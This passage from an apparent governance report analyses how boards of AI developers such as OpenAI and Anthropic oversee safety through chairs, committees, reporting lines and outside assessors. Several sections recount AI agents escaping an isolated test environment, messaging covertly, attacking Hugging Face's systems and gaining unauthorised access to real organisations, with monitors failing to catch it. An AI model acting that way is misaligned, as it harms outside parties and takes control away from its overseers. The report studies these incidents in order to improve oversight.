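A mission-driven developer has particular reason to ask whether a separate chair makes a board more willing to dismiss a chief executive. Vidhan Goyal and Chul Park found in *Board Leadership Structure and CEO Turnover* (2002) that chief executives were less likely to lose their jobs over poor results if they also chaired the board. In 1992 Britain's Cadbury Committee recommended that companies separate the two jobs and appoint at least three non-executive directors. Jay Dahya, John McConnell and Nickolaos Travlos found in *The Cadbury Committee, Corporate Performance, and Top Management Turnover* (2002) that companies that adopted the recommendations became more likely to replace their top executive after poor performance. But the study attributed this to the additional non-executive directors rather than the separate chair.

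*Powerful CEOs and Their Impact on Corporate Performance* (2005), by Renée Adams, Heitor Almeida and Daniel Ferreira, found that companies with powerful chief executives had more variable results, with more very good and very bad outcomes. Chief executives counted as powerful if they had founded the company, held several top titles or were the only insider on the board. An investor who owns shares in hundreds of companies can tolerate this variability, but it is worse for the public if the bad outcome is an accident with a dangerous AI model.

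These studies would generally class both OpenAI in 2023 and Anthropic today as having separate chairs, because neither board's chair is also the chief executive. But having a chair who is also the company's president, and so answers to the chief executive, is closer to combining the two roles than the word "separate" suggests.

### Remedies

An outside chair is the most valuable of the usual remedies. In 2023, such a chair could have put the directors' concerns about Altman on the agenda months before they became a reason to remove him. OpenAI now has an outside chair, Bret Taylor, though his company builds its products on OpenAI's models. The main drawback is that an outside chair works part-time and relies on management to learn what is urgent.

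Regular sessions without executives take little effort to hold. Nasdaq expects independent directors to meet alone at least twice a year, and a board could hold such a session at the end of every meeting. The chief executive would then have no reason to see these sessions as a sign of trouble. OpenAI's outside directors would have found it much easier to share what they knew in the autumn of 2023 if they had already been meeting alone every month.

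A board can also let the chief executive attend its meetings without a vote. Many American charities do this, and OpenAI Group already has two non-voting observers. The executive's legal duties would remain, since Delaware's Supreme Court held in *Gantler v. Stephens* (2009) that officers owe the same duties as directors. The effect would depend on the board. Removing Altman's vote would have given OpenAI's outside directors a majority in 2023, but on the Group's present board a majority is five votes with or without his. At Anthropic, with one seat empty, removing both Amodeis' votes would turn a possible 3–3 tie into a 3–1 majority for the Trust's appointees. A founder might see the proposal as a first step towards dismissal, so it would be easier to adopt when hiring a new chief executive.

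Allowing only one executive on the board, as OpenAI in effect does, prevents executives from forming a bloc. The best argument against this limit is that outside directors then learn about the company mainly from the person they are judging. *Home Alone* (2017), by Michelle Zorn and colleagues, found that American companies whose chief executive was the only inside director paid that executive more, had more financial misconduct and performed worse. A second insider can also give the board a ready replacement. Shawn Mobbs found in *CEOs Under Fire* (2013) that chief executives were more likely to lose their jobs for poor performance if another executive with a strong outside reputation sat on the board.

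OpenAI's experience supports both sides of the debate over having insiders on the board. Sutskever gave the outsiders information as well as the deciding vote, but he depended on the company in ways that they did not, and he soon changed sides. Glass Lewis thought the board had been "oblivious to the motivations" of employees and investors even though half its members worked at OpenAI, so having insiders on the board does not guarantee that the outsiders will hear what they need to know.

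Directors can get much of an insider's knowledge without giving another executive a vote, by having the heads of safety, finance and legal affairs report to them regularly without the chief executive present. This matters more as a company grows. Palazzolo's organisation chart *Anthropic*, last updated in May 2026, put the company's staff at around 3,000, up from roughly 300 in December 2023. These officers will speak candidly only if the chief executive cannot dismiss them for it. Under European banking law, no one can remove a bank's head of risk management without the consent of the bank's supervisory body, and an AI developer's board could adopt the same rule for its head of safety.

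## Technical expertise and safety committees

One criticism of the directors who removed Altman is that they had little experience of running large organisations. Sutskever, who voted with them, said in a 2025 deposition that the board had rushed the process because it was inexperienced. Taylor, the new chair, evidently saw the same gap. When he introduced three more directors in March 2024, he stressed their experience of leading global organisations and dealing with regulators.

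In May 2024, Toner complained that Altman had misinformed the board about OpenAI's safety processes. Her complaint was about his conduct, but it also meant that the outside directors had no means of checking for themselves. D'Angelo was a programmer and Toner studied AI policy, but Sutskever was the only director who had led research on large AI models, and he worked for Altman. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) had raised the general problem before the crisis. Many directors work part-time and rely on what management tells them, so they need an independent ally inside the company and enough knowledge of risk to act on what they hear.

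The two complaints, about management experience and technical expertise, call for different recruits. A former chief executive may know how to dismiss someone without losing the staff but be unable to tell a good safety evaluation from a poor one, while a researcher may have the opposite strengths. OpenAI addressed the lack of management experience first. According to Time magazine, the board OpenAI began to build after the crisis was better suited to a high-growth company than to a research lab worried about dangerous AI.

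### Skills on the boards in late 2026

The table lists the people with substantial experience in each field as of November 2026. Some appear more than once.

| Field | OpenAI Foundation (11 directors) | OpenAI Group (9 directors) | Anthropic's board (6 directors, 1 vacancy) | The Trust (4 trustees, 1 vacancy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI research | Kolter, Christiano | None | Dario Amodei | None |
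| AI safety | Kolter, Christiano | None | Dario and Daniela Amodei | None |
| Security | Nakasone | Nakasone | None | Fontaine |
| Finance | Ogunlesi, Vélez, Vince | Ogunlesi, Vélez, Vince | Liddell, Razavi | Bernanke |
| Government | Nakasone, Christiano | Nakasone | Liddell | Bernanke, Fontaine |
| Managing a large company | Altman, Taylor, Desmond-Hellmann, Seligman, Vélez, Vince | The same six | Hastings, Liddell, Narasimhan, both Amodeis | None |

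OpenAI Group's board now has plenty of management experience, but no AI researcher has a vote on it. Kolter and Christiano attend only as observers. At Anthropic, the one AI researcher on the board is the chief executive, so the outside directors depend on the technical knowledge of the person they are supposed to supervise. OpenAI's outside directors also depended on an insider's technical knowledge in 2023, but that insider was not the chief executive.

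The July 2026 appointments of the bankers Vélez and Vince prepared OpenAI for a possible share sale, and Asianet Newsable linked them to a wider effort to strengthen its governance after the 2023 crisis. Listing rules encourage companies to appoint directors with financial backgrounds. Nasdaq requires at least one member of a company's audit committee to have real financial experience, but its rules do not require an AI developer to have a director who can understand a model evaluation.

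Christiano's arrival in September addressed the technical gap, at least at the OpenAI Foundation. The Foundation credited him with foundational work on reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that uses people's judgments of a model's answers to improve it. His view of AI risk is unusually grave for a director of an AI developer. He put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at roughly 4% in the next year and 15% in the next three, but warned that these were subjective beliefs, not the output of a model.

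Anthropic's Trust, by contrast, lost its AI safety specialist when Christiano left in April 2024, and none of the present trustees has made a career in the field. Yet the cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) describes the trustees' intended expertise as "AI safety, national security, public policy, and social enterprise". Fontaine has national security experience from the National Security Council, the State Department and four years on the Defense Policy Board. Bernanke will advise on how AI affects economies and workforces, according to Quartz. CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body* describes Stubbs as an experimental physicist who was on one of the teams that discovered the accelerating expansion of the universe. He can presumably judge technical evidence, but his field is not AI safety.

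This supports Mowshowitz's view that the Trust looks like a body for good governance and not for AI safety. A defender could answer that trustees choose directors and do not approve models, so they mainly need to be good judges of people. The Trust's chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, has described its role as appointing directors who will balance the company's commitments to its stockholders and its mission. But none of the three current directors the Trust chose is an AI specialist either. One of the four board seats the trustees fill is empty, so they could appoint a specialist to it.

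### What studies of directors' expertise find

Research on ordinary companies suggests that independent directors who know the industry supervise better. In *Industry Expertise of Independent Directors and Board Monitoring* (2015), Cong Wang, Fei Xie and Min Zhu found that the link between poor performance and the chief executive's dismissal was stronger where more independent directors had worked in the industry. Companies with such directors on their audit committees also manipulated reported earnings less.

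Expertise does not guarantee caution, though. *Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance* (2014), by Bernadette Minton, Jérôme Taillard and Rohan Williamson, found that American banks with more financial experts among their independent directors took more risk before the crisis of 2007–2008 and did worse during it. The experts seem to have supported the risk-taking. *Financial Expertise of Directors* (2008), by Burak Güner, Ulrike Malmendier and Geoffrey Tate, found that companies borrowed more after commercial bankers joined their boards, but that the extra money went mostly to companies with good credit and poor investment opportunities, which suited lenders better than stockholders. An AI developer that recruits directors from its own industry may similarly get people who understand the dangers well but have grown used to them.

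In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli scored American bank holding companies on the strength and independence of their risk management. Their measures included whether the chief risk officer was a senior and well-paid executive, and how often the board's risk committee met. Banks that scored well before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans and less risk of extreme losses during it. This does not prove that strong risk management caused the better results, because cautious banks may choose to have strong risk officers. But it suggests that directors need capable staff under them with the standing to disagree with management.

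AI developers have made few written commitments on risk governance. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the published safety policies of twelve companies against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 20% for risk governance and zero for having a dedicated executive risk officer. Only Anthropic, which scored 75%, described such a post in detail. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. These scores measure written commitments, so a company may do better or worse in practice.

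### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's board created the first version of the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) at the end of May 2024, two weeks after Sutskever and Jan Leike, who co-led the company's research on controlling highly advanced AI, announced they were leaving. Leike said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman sat on the committee, which could only make recommendations. After a 90-day review, the committee recommended its own restructuring, according to The Decoder.

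In September 2024 Altman left the committee and Kolter took the chair. The other members were D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman, as Engadget reported. The new committee could supervise safety evaluations and delay a launch until OpenAI had dealt with the committee's concerns, according to Fortune (2024). It was less clear whether the committee could delay a launch alone, because The Decoder described that power as shared with the full board, where Altman had a vote.

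The October 2025 agreements with the two attorneys general strengthened the SSC's position. As a committee of the Foundation, it has a contractual right to approve the Group's actions on safety and security, and can require the company to reduce a risk or, if necessary, stop a release. According to UNB, Kolter has "full observation rights" on the Group's board, including access to its meetings and all safety-related information. In an interview published by Fortune (2025), he said the committee was concerned with "the entire swath of safety and security issues" that arise with widely used AI, not only existential dangers.

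The limits of this power are less clear. Not For Private Gain pointed out that OpenAI has published neither the contract nor the board resolution that sets out the SSC's authority, and has not said what it counts as a safety and security decision. Releasing a new model clearly qualifies, but outsiders cannot tell whether resuming a risky training run does.

Christiano's appointment gave the SSC five members, if the other four have stayed. With all five voting, a decision takes three votes, so the two AI researchers cannot stop a release without persuading at least one of D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman. Those three also sit on the Group's board.

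All the members work part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation has any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. As of September, the Foundation also had no chief executive. OpenAI Group supplies the Foundation with staff under a secret agreement, and employees on loan from the company would be checking their own managers' work. At the Musk trial, Taylor called the Foundation a "grantmaking organization" and said that OpenAI Group "ensures safety". He was answering a question about research staff, but the description was odd because the SSC belongs to the Foundation.

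Senior managers brief the SSC on the safety evaluations for major releases, so it mostly sees the results of tests that the company has designed and run, though it can ask for more. Kolter testified at the trial that the committee had formally requested a delay twice and that its requests for further data had delayed models on many other occasions, and he said that nobody had pushed back.

This is better evidence than a written power. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) argues that an authority to stop is "a claim, not a fact" until someone has used or tested it. The paper asks companies to name the person who owns each decision, the date an arrangement took effect and a number that somebody else can measure. Kolter supplied a number, but the public does not know which models he meant, when the committee delayed them or why. The committee may have held back a dangerous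 system for months, or waited a week for missing paperwork. The lack of pushback could mean that management respects the committee, or that the committee has never asked management to give up much.

### Anthropic's safety and risk committee

Anthropic's safety and risk committee has two members, Narasimhan and Liddell, according to a Reuters report in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard. The Trust elected both, so neither owes his seat to the founders' votes. Narasimhan has overseen the development and approval of more than 35 new medicines, so he knows an industry in which companies must show regulators that a product is safe before selling it. Liddell has been chief financial officer of Microsoft and General Motors and deputy White House chief of staff (Anthropic, 2026). Neither has a background in AI research, and Narasimhan also has a large drug company to run.

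Under Delaware's default rules, both members of a two-person committee must attend and agree, so either can prevent it from acting. The Reuters report does not mention any power to delay a release. Under the version of Anthropic's safety policy that took effect in October 2024, the chief executive and a designated safety officer decided whether a model was safe enough to deploy, then informed the board and the Trust. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. If the committee cannot stop a release itself, it has to persuade the full board, where the Trust's appointees hold only three of the six filled seats.

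### What the committees did in 2026

In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's AI agents escaped an isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 1,200 agents that should have been unable to communicate had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and around 700 took part in the attack. Not For Private Gain recounts that OpenAI had warning as early as May, when a team noticed the agents communicating. On 27 June, staff investigating suspicious activity traced it to the evaluation, but advised that stopping it "was not required". After a server crashed on 4 July, OpenAI patched it and resumed testing three days later.

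It is not publicly known whether anyone told the SSC about these events before the attack. OpenAI has since said that the committee will oversee its investigation. A veto over releases could not have prevented the attack, because the models were still in testing. The SSC's remit also covers model development, but its members could have acted only if someone had told them what was happening.

OpenAI then paused much of its model development for two weeks and restarted its largest training run on 28 August, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says upcoming model is so capable it requires stronger guardrails*. OpenAI has not made clear whether the SSC ordered the pause, approved it or only heard about it.

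The next test was GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, reported that the model had reached the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity under the Preparedness Framework, the policy OpenAI uses to decide whether a model is safe to release. Astra could find unknown security flaws in well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI began giving selected organisations access two days later. The SSC presumably reviewed such a major release, but its decision and reasons are not public. It may also have had no agreed standard to apply. OpenAI had said it would update the framework before any model became this capable, but according to Not For Private Gain it had not yet done so. Christiano joined the committee on 9 September, after the release had begun.

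Later that month Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which in internal tests had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. A board safety committee exists to make this kind of decision, and again it is unclear who made it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, states that the company held the model back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. It adds that the company's determinations "may be" reviewed with an internal advisory group and overseen by the SSC. That is much weaker than a right of approval, although a company's blog post is not a legal document.

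Kolter testified in the spring, so the two formal delays he described cannot have been part of these events. The SSC may have been responsible for the decisions of the summer and autumn, or OpenAI's managers may have made them alone and told the committee afterwards. Either way, the pauses probably made the public safer. But they show only that OpenAI's managers were willing to stop, and the SSC matters most when they are not. OpenAI could say who made these decisions in the annual public report on its mission that the attorneys general require. The first report was due around the end of October.

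Even less is known about Anthropic's committee. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own evaluations. It found three incidents, and later a fourth, in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations. There is no public account of what the safety and risk committee did about them, or public confirmation that it existed at the time.

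### Boeing's safety committee

Boeing set up a similar committee long enough ago for its results to be known. Two of its 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Until then, no board committee had been responsible for aircraft safety. Boeing's stockholders sued the directors, and in 2021 Delaware's Court of Chancery let the main claim proceed. The court relied on *Marchand v. Barnhill*, in which the state's Supreme Court had held that directors must make a good-faith effort to monitor the risks most central to the business. The Boeing case ended in a $237.5 million settlement, which insurers paid, and a commitment to have more directors with experience in aviation, engineering or product safety.

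Boeing's board created a permanent Aerospace Safety Committee in August 2019. It also recruited a former head of GE's aircraft-engine business and a retired admiral who had run the US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme, so it had relevant expertise. But in January 2024 a panel blew out of a 737 MAX shortly after take-off because workers had not reinstalled four bolts. Everyone on board survived. An expert panel convened by the Federal Aviation Administration reported the next month that Boeing's senior managers and its other employees had very different views of the company's safety culture. The National Transportation Safety Board later blamed the accident on Boeing's failure to train, guide and supervise its factory workers adequately.

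The committee may have prevented other accidents, but more than four years of expert oversight had not fixed a basic problem in the factory. The workers who removed the panel had not made the required record, so no report about it could have reached the directors, and their expertise was of little help. OpenAI had a similar gap in its monitoring in July 2026. It had software to monitor its models' reasoning for signs of trouble, but acknowledged that these monitors "did not run on the evaluations in this incident".

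### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a voluntary safety accord (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord asks each company for four layers of oversight, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The company monitors its models during training and deployment, an internal team checks that this monitoring works, and an outside auditor or evaluator checks it again. An independent board committee receives reports from both the internal team and the outside reviewer, and must make sure that the company fixes the problems they find.

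The two reporting lines are the most useful part of this design, because directors can compare employees' reports with an outsider's. But the accord is not a law, and it sets no common testing method. Each company designates its own committee and will presumably use its own definition of independence. Business Standard's account also mentions no power to halt training or a release, so a committee under the accord would get regular reports but might be unable to stop either one. OpenAI's SSC, by contrast, can stop releases but has no known staff.

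Schuett and colleagues, writing about ethics boards more generally, concluded that a board's influence over releases depends on its members' expertise, its resources, and whether its decisions bind the company. They gave the example of Axon, a maker of police equipment, where nine of the eleven ethics board members resigned in 2022 after the company, without consulting them, announced plans for Taser-armed drones in schools. They also warned that other teams may check risks less carefully if they expect the board to catch mistakes.

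A committee of directors has more legal power than Axon's advisers had, but managers can bypass it in the same way if they decide what it sees. The obvious remedy is to let the committee hire and pay a few technical staff of its own, and to require employees to refer certain events to it automatically. The list of events should be short, because too broad a rule would overwhelm part-time directors with minor incidents, but it should include unauthorised communication between agents and any escape from a test environment. With such a rule, the SSC would have heard about OpenAI's agents in May, two months before they attacked Hugging Face.

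## What directors are told and can find out

OpenAI's directors could legally dismiss Altman in 2023, but they relied on him for most of what they knew about the company. Toner, McCauley and Zilis testified in 2026 that he had not told the board about important matters. McCauley told the court that the board's main way of overseeing the company "was being called into question" because directors no longer trusted the information they received, according to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*.

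### What OpenAI's directors say they were not told

The best-known complaint is that the board was not told in advance about ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched in November 2022. "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter," Toner said in an interview quoted in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024). She repeated the claim under oath, and *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (Khaleej Times, 2026) reports that Zilis supported it, saying the board had "voiced extreme concern" about a release "without any semblance of board communication". Zilis has ties to Musk, but she also testified that she had considered Altman a friend.

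In a 2024 reply to Toner in The Economist, Taylor and Summers wrote that OpenAI had released ChatGPT as a research project, using a model that had already been available for more than eight months. This is a fair answer to any suggestion that Altman hid a dangerous new system. It also points to a weakness in relying on managers to report whatever they think important, since even a candid chief executive might not have thought the launch worth mentioning. According to The Atlantic, OpenAI employees bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000.

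Nobody disputes the basic facts about the OpenAI Startup Fund. Axios (2024) reported that Altman legally owned the fund, which had $175 million in commitments by May 2023, some from Microsoft. According to Hu's *OpenAI removes Sam Altman's ownership of its Startup Fund*, he also raised the money and made the investment decisions. OpenAI replied that the arrangement was temporary, but that does not answer Toner's complaint that Altman never told the board about it. The board needed to know about the fund to decide for itself whether he was independent.

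Toner's most serious complaint was about safety reviews. OpenAI and Microsoft had set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review potentially risky models before release. Toner said in her deposition that OpenAI's directors learned after the release of GPT-4 that Microsoft had put out a version without the safety board's approval (Local News Matters, 2026). In November 2023, OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo without a review, and Altman told the directors it did not need one. Murati testified that Altman had also told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the safety board. Asked whether he had been telling the truth, she said "no" (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO*).

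Altman has not publicly answered these claims about safety reviews in detail. When Musk's lawyer put the directors' accusations of dishonesty to Altman in court, he mostly asked to see the specific testimony or said he was not aware of it (Gold and Delouya, 2026, *There was a 'morale boost' when Elon Musk left OpenAI*). Taylor and Summers wrote that they had found him "highly forthcoming" in six months of almost daily contact, but this is evidence about his dealings with the new board and does not show what he told the old one.

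Zilis also described a case in which Altman followed the disclosure rules. When OpenAI considered buying power from Helion, he and Brockman disclosed their financial interests and did not vote. She still thought the proposal was "super out of left field", because Helion had not shown that its fusion technology worked at scale. Directors knew from the disclosure who might profit, but they also needed to know why management had chosen Helion.

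### The right to inspect and the duty to monitor

Delaware law lets a director examine the corporation's books and records for any purpose reasonably related to the job. If the company refuses, the director can go to the Court of Chancery, where the company must prove that the purpose is improper. Stockholders must show a proper purpose themselves, and since 2025 the statute has generally limited them to formal documents such as minutes and the papers that went to the board.

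These rights are not well suited to a controlling body outside the company. Christiano and Kolter, who sit only on the OpenAI Foundation's board, depend largely on the Foundation's contracts to see OpenAI Group's records. The SSC reviews models during development and after release, according to SD Times' *OpenAI announces changes to its safety and security practices*. But its contract is secret, so outsiders don't know whether it can question any employee or search raw test records.

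The trustees of Anthropic's Trust are not company directors either. In its 2023 announcement, Anthropic said it must notify the Trust of certain actions that could significantly alter the company or its business. That helps with a merger but may not cover a failed safety test. As a stockholder, the Trust can also ask to inspect records, though it would mostly get documents that the board had already seen. In *Kalisman v. Friedman*, the court said that when a director openly serves as a stockholder's representative, the stockholder is generally entitled to the same information as the director. This probably does not apply to the directors chosen by the Trust, because the Trust's designers gave them the ordinary duties of a board, not instructions to represent the trustees. The Trust's surest way to learn more is to elect directors who ask questions.

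The law also requires directors to try in good faith to make sure that their company has a system that brings them information. Delaware's Court of Chancery set out this standard in *Caremark* (1996), and the state's Supreme Court adopted it in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006). Directors breach their duty of loyalty if they completely fail to set up such a system, or if they have one and consciously ignore the information it provides.

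In *Marchand v. Barnhill*, a board allegedly had no system for monitoring food safety. In 2015, ice cream from the Texas company Blue Bell caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. Blue Bell recalled all its products and laid off more than a third of its workforce. A stockholder obtained the board's minutes and sued, alleging that the board had no committee for food safety, no regular time for discussing it and no rule requiring managers to report problems. Managers had received test results showing contamination, but the minutes did not record anyone telling the directors. Blue Bell argued that it had followed food regulations and that managers regularly reported on operations. The Delaware Supreme Court held that this was not enough to have the case dismissed, because food safety was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream. The parties settled for $60 million.

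Controlling its own models is arguably just as critical to an AI developer. But *Caremark* requires only a good-faith effort, so a poor reporting system may satisfy it. Courts have mostly applied the duty to risks of breaking the law, and there are few laws on testing AI models. Stockholders usually bring these cases, and a nonprofit has none. A 2023 decision about McDonald's may prove more useful. The Court of Chancery held that officers have a duty of oversight too, which includes reporting serious warning signs to their superiors or the board. An AI developer's head of safety could cite that duty when colleagues want to keep a problem quiet.

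A director's right to inspect records is useful only if the director suspects that something is missing. OpenAI's directors could have demanded the safety review of GPT-4 Turbo, but they had no obvious reason to look for a document that Altman said was unnecessary. Nathan Labenz, an outside tester of GPT-4, recalled that directors had not tried the model before its early release and did not know how easily users could get around its safeguards. Delaware law also protects directors who rely in good faith on what officers tell them, so a director who never checks may face no legal consequences.

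In *What Do Boards Really Do?* (2013), Miriam Schwartz-Ziv and Michael Weisbach used the board minutes of eleven companies partly owned by the Israeli government to study how often directors check what managers tell them. Managers presented the board with only one option on 99% of the issues discussed. Directors asked for more information on 8% of issues and disagreed with the chief executive on 2.5%. Minutes leave out informal conversations, but these boards evidently relied mostly on what managers chose to bring them.

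### Why a chief executive may tell a tough board less

Renée Adams and Daniel Ferreira's *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (2007) explains why making a board tougher can leave it less well informed. In their model, the chief executive knows more than the directors and decides how much to tell them. He wants the better advice that informed directors give, but he doesn't want them to be better able to overrule him.

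In a simplified version of the model, the chief executive weighs what he gains from good advice, *A*, against what he loses if the board overrules him, *L*. The chance of being overruled is *p₀* if he conceals what he knows and *p₁* if he shares it, so he shares when *A* is greater than (*p₁* − *p₀*) × *L*.

Suppose *A* is 2 and *L* is 10. A friendly board would overrule him 10% of the time without his information and 20% of the time with it. Sharing gains him 2 and adds an expected loss of 1, so he shares. A tough board would overrule him 20% of the time without the information and 60% with it. Sharing would now add an expected loss of 4, so he keeps quiet. The tough board therefore overrules him as often as the friendly one, but with less information.

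Adams and Ferreira concluded that stockholders may sometimes do better with a friendly board. Such a board is a poor choice for protecting the public, since a chief executive might confide in friendly directors because they would never stop him. But their result depends on the chief executive controlling what directors learn. If directors can get the same facts elsewhere, he gains little by concealing them and loses the board's advice.

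Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas found that outside directors help only where information is easy to obtain, which supports part of this theory. They compared companies in 2000 and 2005, before and after new rules required audit committees to have at least three directors, all outsiders. They judged how hard it was to learn about each company by how many financial analysts followed it, how much the analysts' forecasts differed, and how inaccurate those forecasts were.

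Anthropic's stock market listing should make its finances easier to follow, but financial analysts are unlikely to notice if an AI agent escapes from a test. Outside directors of an AI developer may therefore learn more about revenue while still depending on management for information about safety.

Directors can learn more about a company through committee work. *What Do Independent Directors Know?* (Enrichetta Ravina and Paola Sapienza, 2010) examined what independent directors earned from trading their own companies' shares. Audit committee members earned more than other independent directors at the same company, which suggests that they knew more. Their committee work gives them regular contact with auditors and financial staff, and a safety committee could have similar contact with the people who test models.

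### Ways for directors to learn more

Mandatory reporting triggers, such as the automatic referrals to the SSC suggested earlier, need to name events that staff can recognise without judging their significance. A rule to report "serious safety incidents" would have failed at OpenAI in May 2026, because the engineers who saw unauthorised traffic did not understand its significance until an audit in July, as Rosenbacke and colleagues recount. They could have followed a rule to report any communication between agents in separate tests.

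Rosenbacke and colleagues also propose a written record of each important decision, completed before anyone acts on it. It would include the name of the person who decided, the evidence, any objections and whether the decision could still be reversed. It would cover releases and earlier choices, including which incidents staff had classed as minor. An outside supervisor would read the full record, and the public would get a summary. Such a record would have shown who at OpenAI decided in June 2026 that the company need not stop the evaluation. A board committee could use the same records, though managers might learn to write them defensively.

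American accounting law shows one way to give directors resources. After the Enron and WorldCom scandals, Congress made the audit committees of listed companies responsible for hiring, paying and overseeing the outside auditor. These committees can also hire their own advisers at the company's expense, and must have a procedure for receiving anonymous complaints about accounting. Anthropic's audit committee has these powers now that the company is listed. Extending them to safety would give a safety committee its own budget, staff and outside experts, and a way for employees to contact it directly.

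Employees are a good source because they often know about problems first. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales examined 216 alleged corporate frauds in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010). Employees exposed about 17% of them, auditors 10% and the federal securities regulator 7%. Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch studied more than a million internal reports in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020). Companies that received more reports went on to have fewer government fines and lawsuits. Many reports may therefore mean that staff trust the system, though well-run companies might also be better at encouraging staff to use it.

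OpenAI announced an anonymous hotline in March 2024. Since January 2026, California has required the largest AI developers to give employees who work on catastrophic risks an anonymous internal reporting channel. The company must share these reports with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, except with anyone accused in a report. This gives directors information that the chief executive cannot filter, but quarterly reports can arrive too late. For example, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face 60 days after they began using their message board on 12 May 2026, so a quarterly report could have reached directors after the attack.

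A hotline also works only if staff believe it is safe to speak. Until 2024, OpenAI threatened in its exit agreements to take away former employees' vested equity if they criticised the company. Altman said he had not known about the provision and should have, so apparently another important fact had not reached the company's leaders. In 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who had been closely involved in METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, reportedly for sharing information improperly with outside collaborators. Mowshowitz argued on thezvi that the dismissals, justified or not, could discourage others from talking to outsiders. They may also discourage employees from talking to directors.

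Internal auditors check whether a company's controls work, and report to the board rather than to the managers who run those controls. In *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2024), Jonas Schuett argued that such a team could give directors a more accurate picture of risk and receive whistleblowers' reports, but warned that it would slow work down and that senior managers might come to control it. The New York Stock Exchange requires listed companies to have an internal audit function, but Nasdaq, where Anthropic is listed, does not.

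Directors with more access may leak secrets or learn something useful to another business they run. At OpenAI, a detailed report on an unreleased model might help Adam D'Angelo judge its safety, but it might also help him plan products at Quora, which he runs. Giving such material to a small committee of directors without competing interests, with technical staff to sort it, is less risky than sending everything to the whole board.

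### When OpenAI learned about its agents

OpenAI's managers also found out late. According to Not For Private Gain, the company took about a week to realise that its own models had attacked Hugging Face, and did so only after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack and reported it to the police. Managers therefore could not have reported it promptly to any board committee. But some employees did know about earlier warning signs, such as the agents' message board and the suspicious activity in June. One employee said that "related incidents have been happening for a while". OpenAI has not said when Altman or any director first heard about them.

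On 16 November 2026, California sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. The state's attorney general alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). In the complaint, he says the company answered his subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. No court has yet ruled on the allegations. OpenAI replied that it had investigated the problem openly, published a technical report and an independent one, and cooperated with his office.

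The suit relies on consumer protection and public nuisance law, not on the directors' duty to monitor. But the directors can no longer say they weren't warned. If more agents escape, a plaintiff could argue that the board saw the warning signs and ignored them, which is the second kind of breach under *Caremark*. The directors can also find out what happened more easily than the attorney general can, because they can ask for internal records without a subpoena.

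OpenAI has already published a reporting standard that the SSC could adopt. In September it promised to disclose incidents publicly "even when significance is uncertain", as Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reported. If staff followed the same rule and sent the committee a one-page notice of each incident, even part-time directors could read the 80 pages that 80 incidents would produce.

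### What the embedded assessors give the board

In September 2026 Anthropic promised outside evaluators permanent access like an employee's, and Altman committed OpenAI to doing the same. On 16 November, the day California sued, OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Known terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
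| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run; the scope of a further assessment of monitoring is not settled |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment evaluations | Six weeks, with about eight more intended in early 2027; no public results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some findings published |

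These assessors will see much that outsiders normally cannot. OpenAI said it would give them some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code, training data and records from its monitoring systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential material, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

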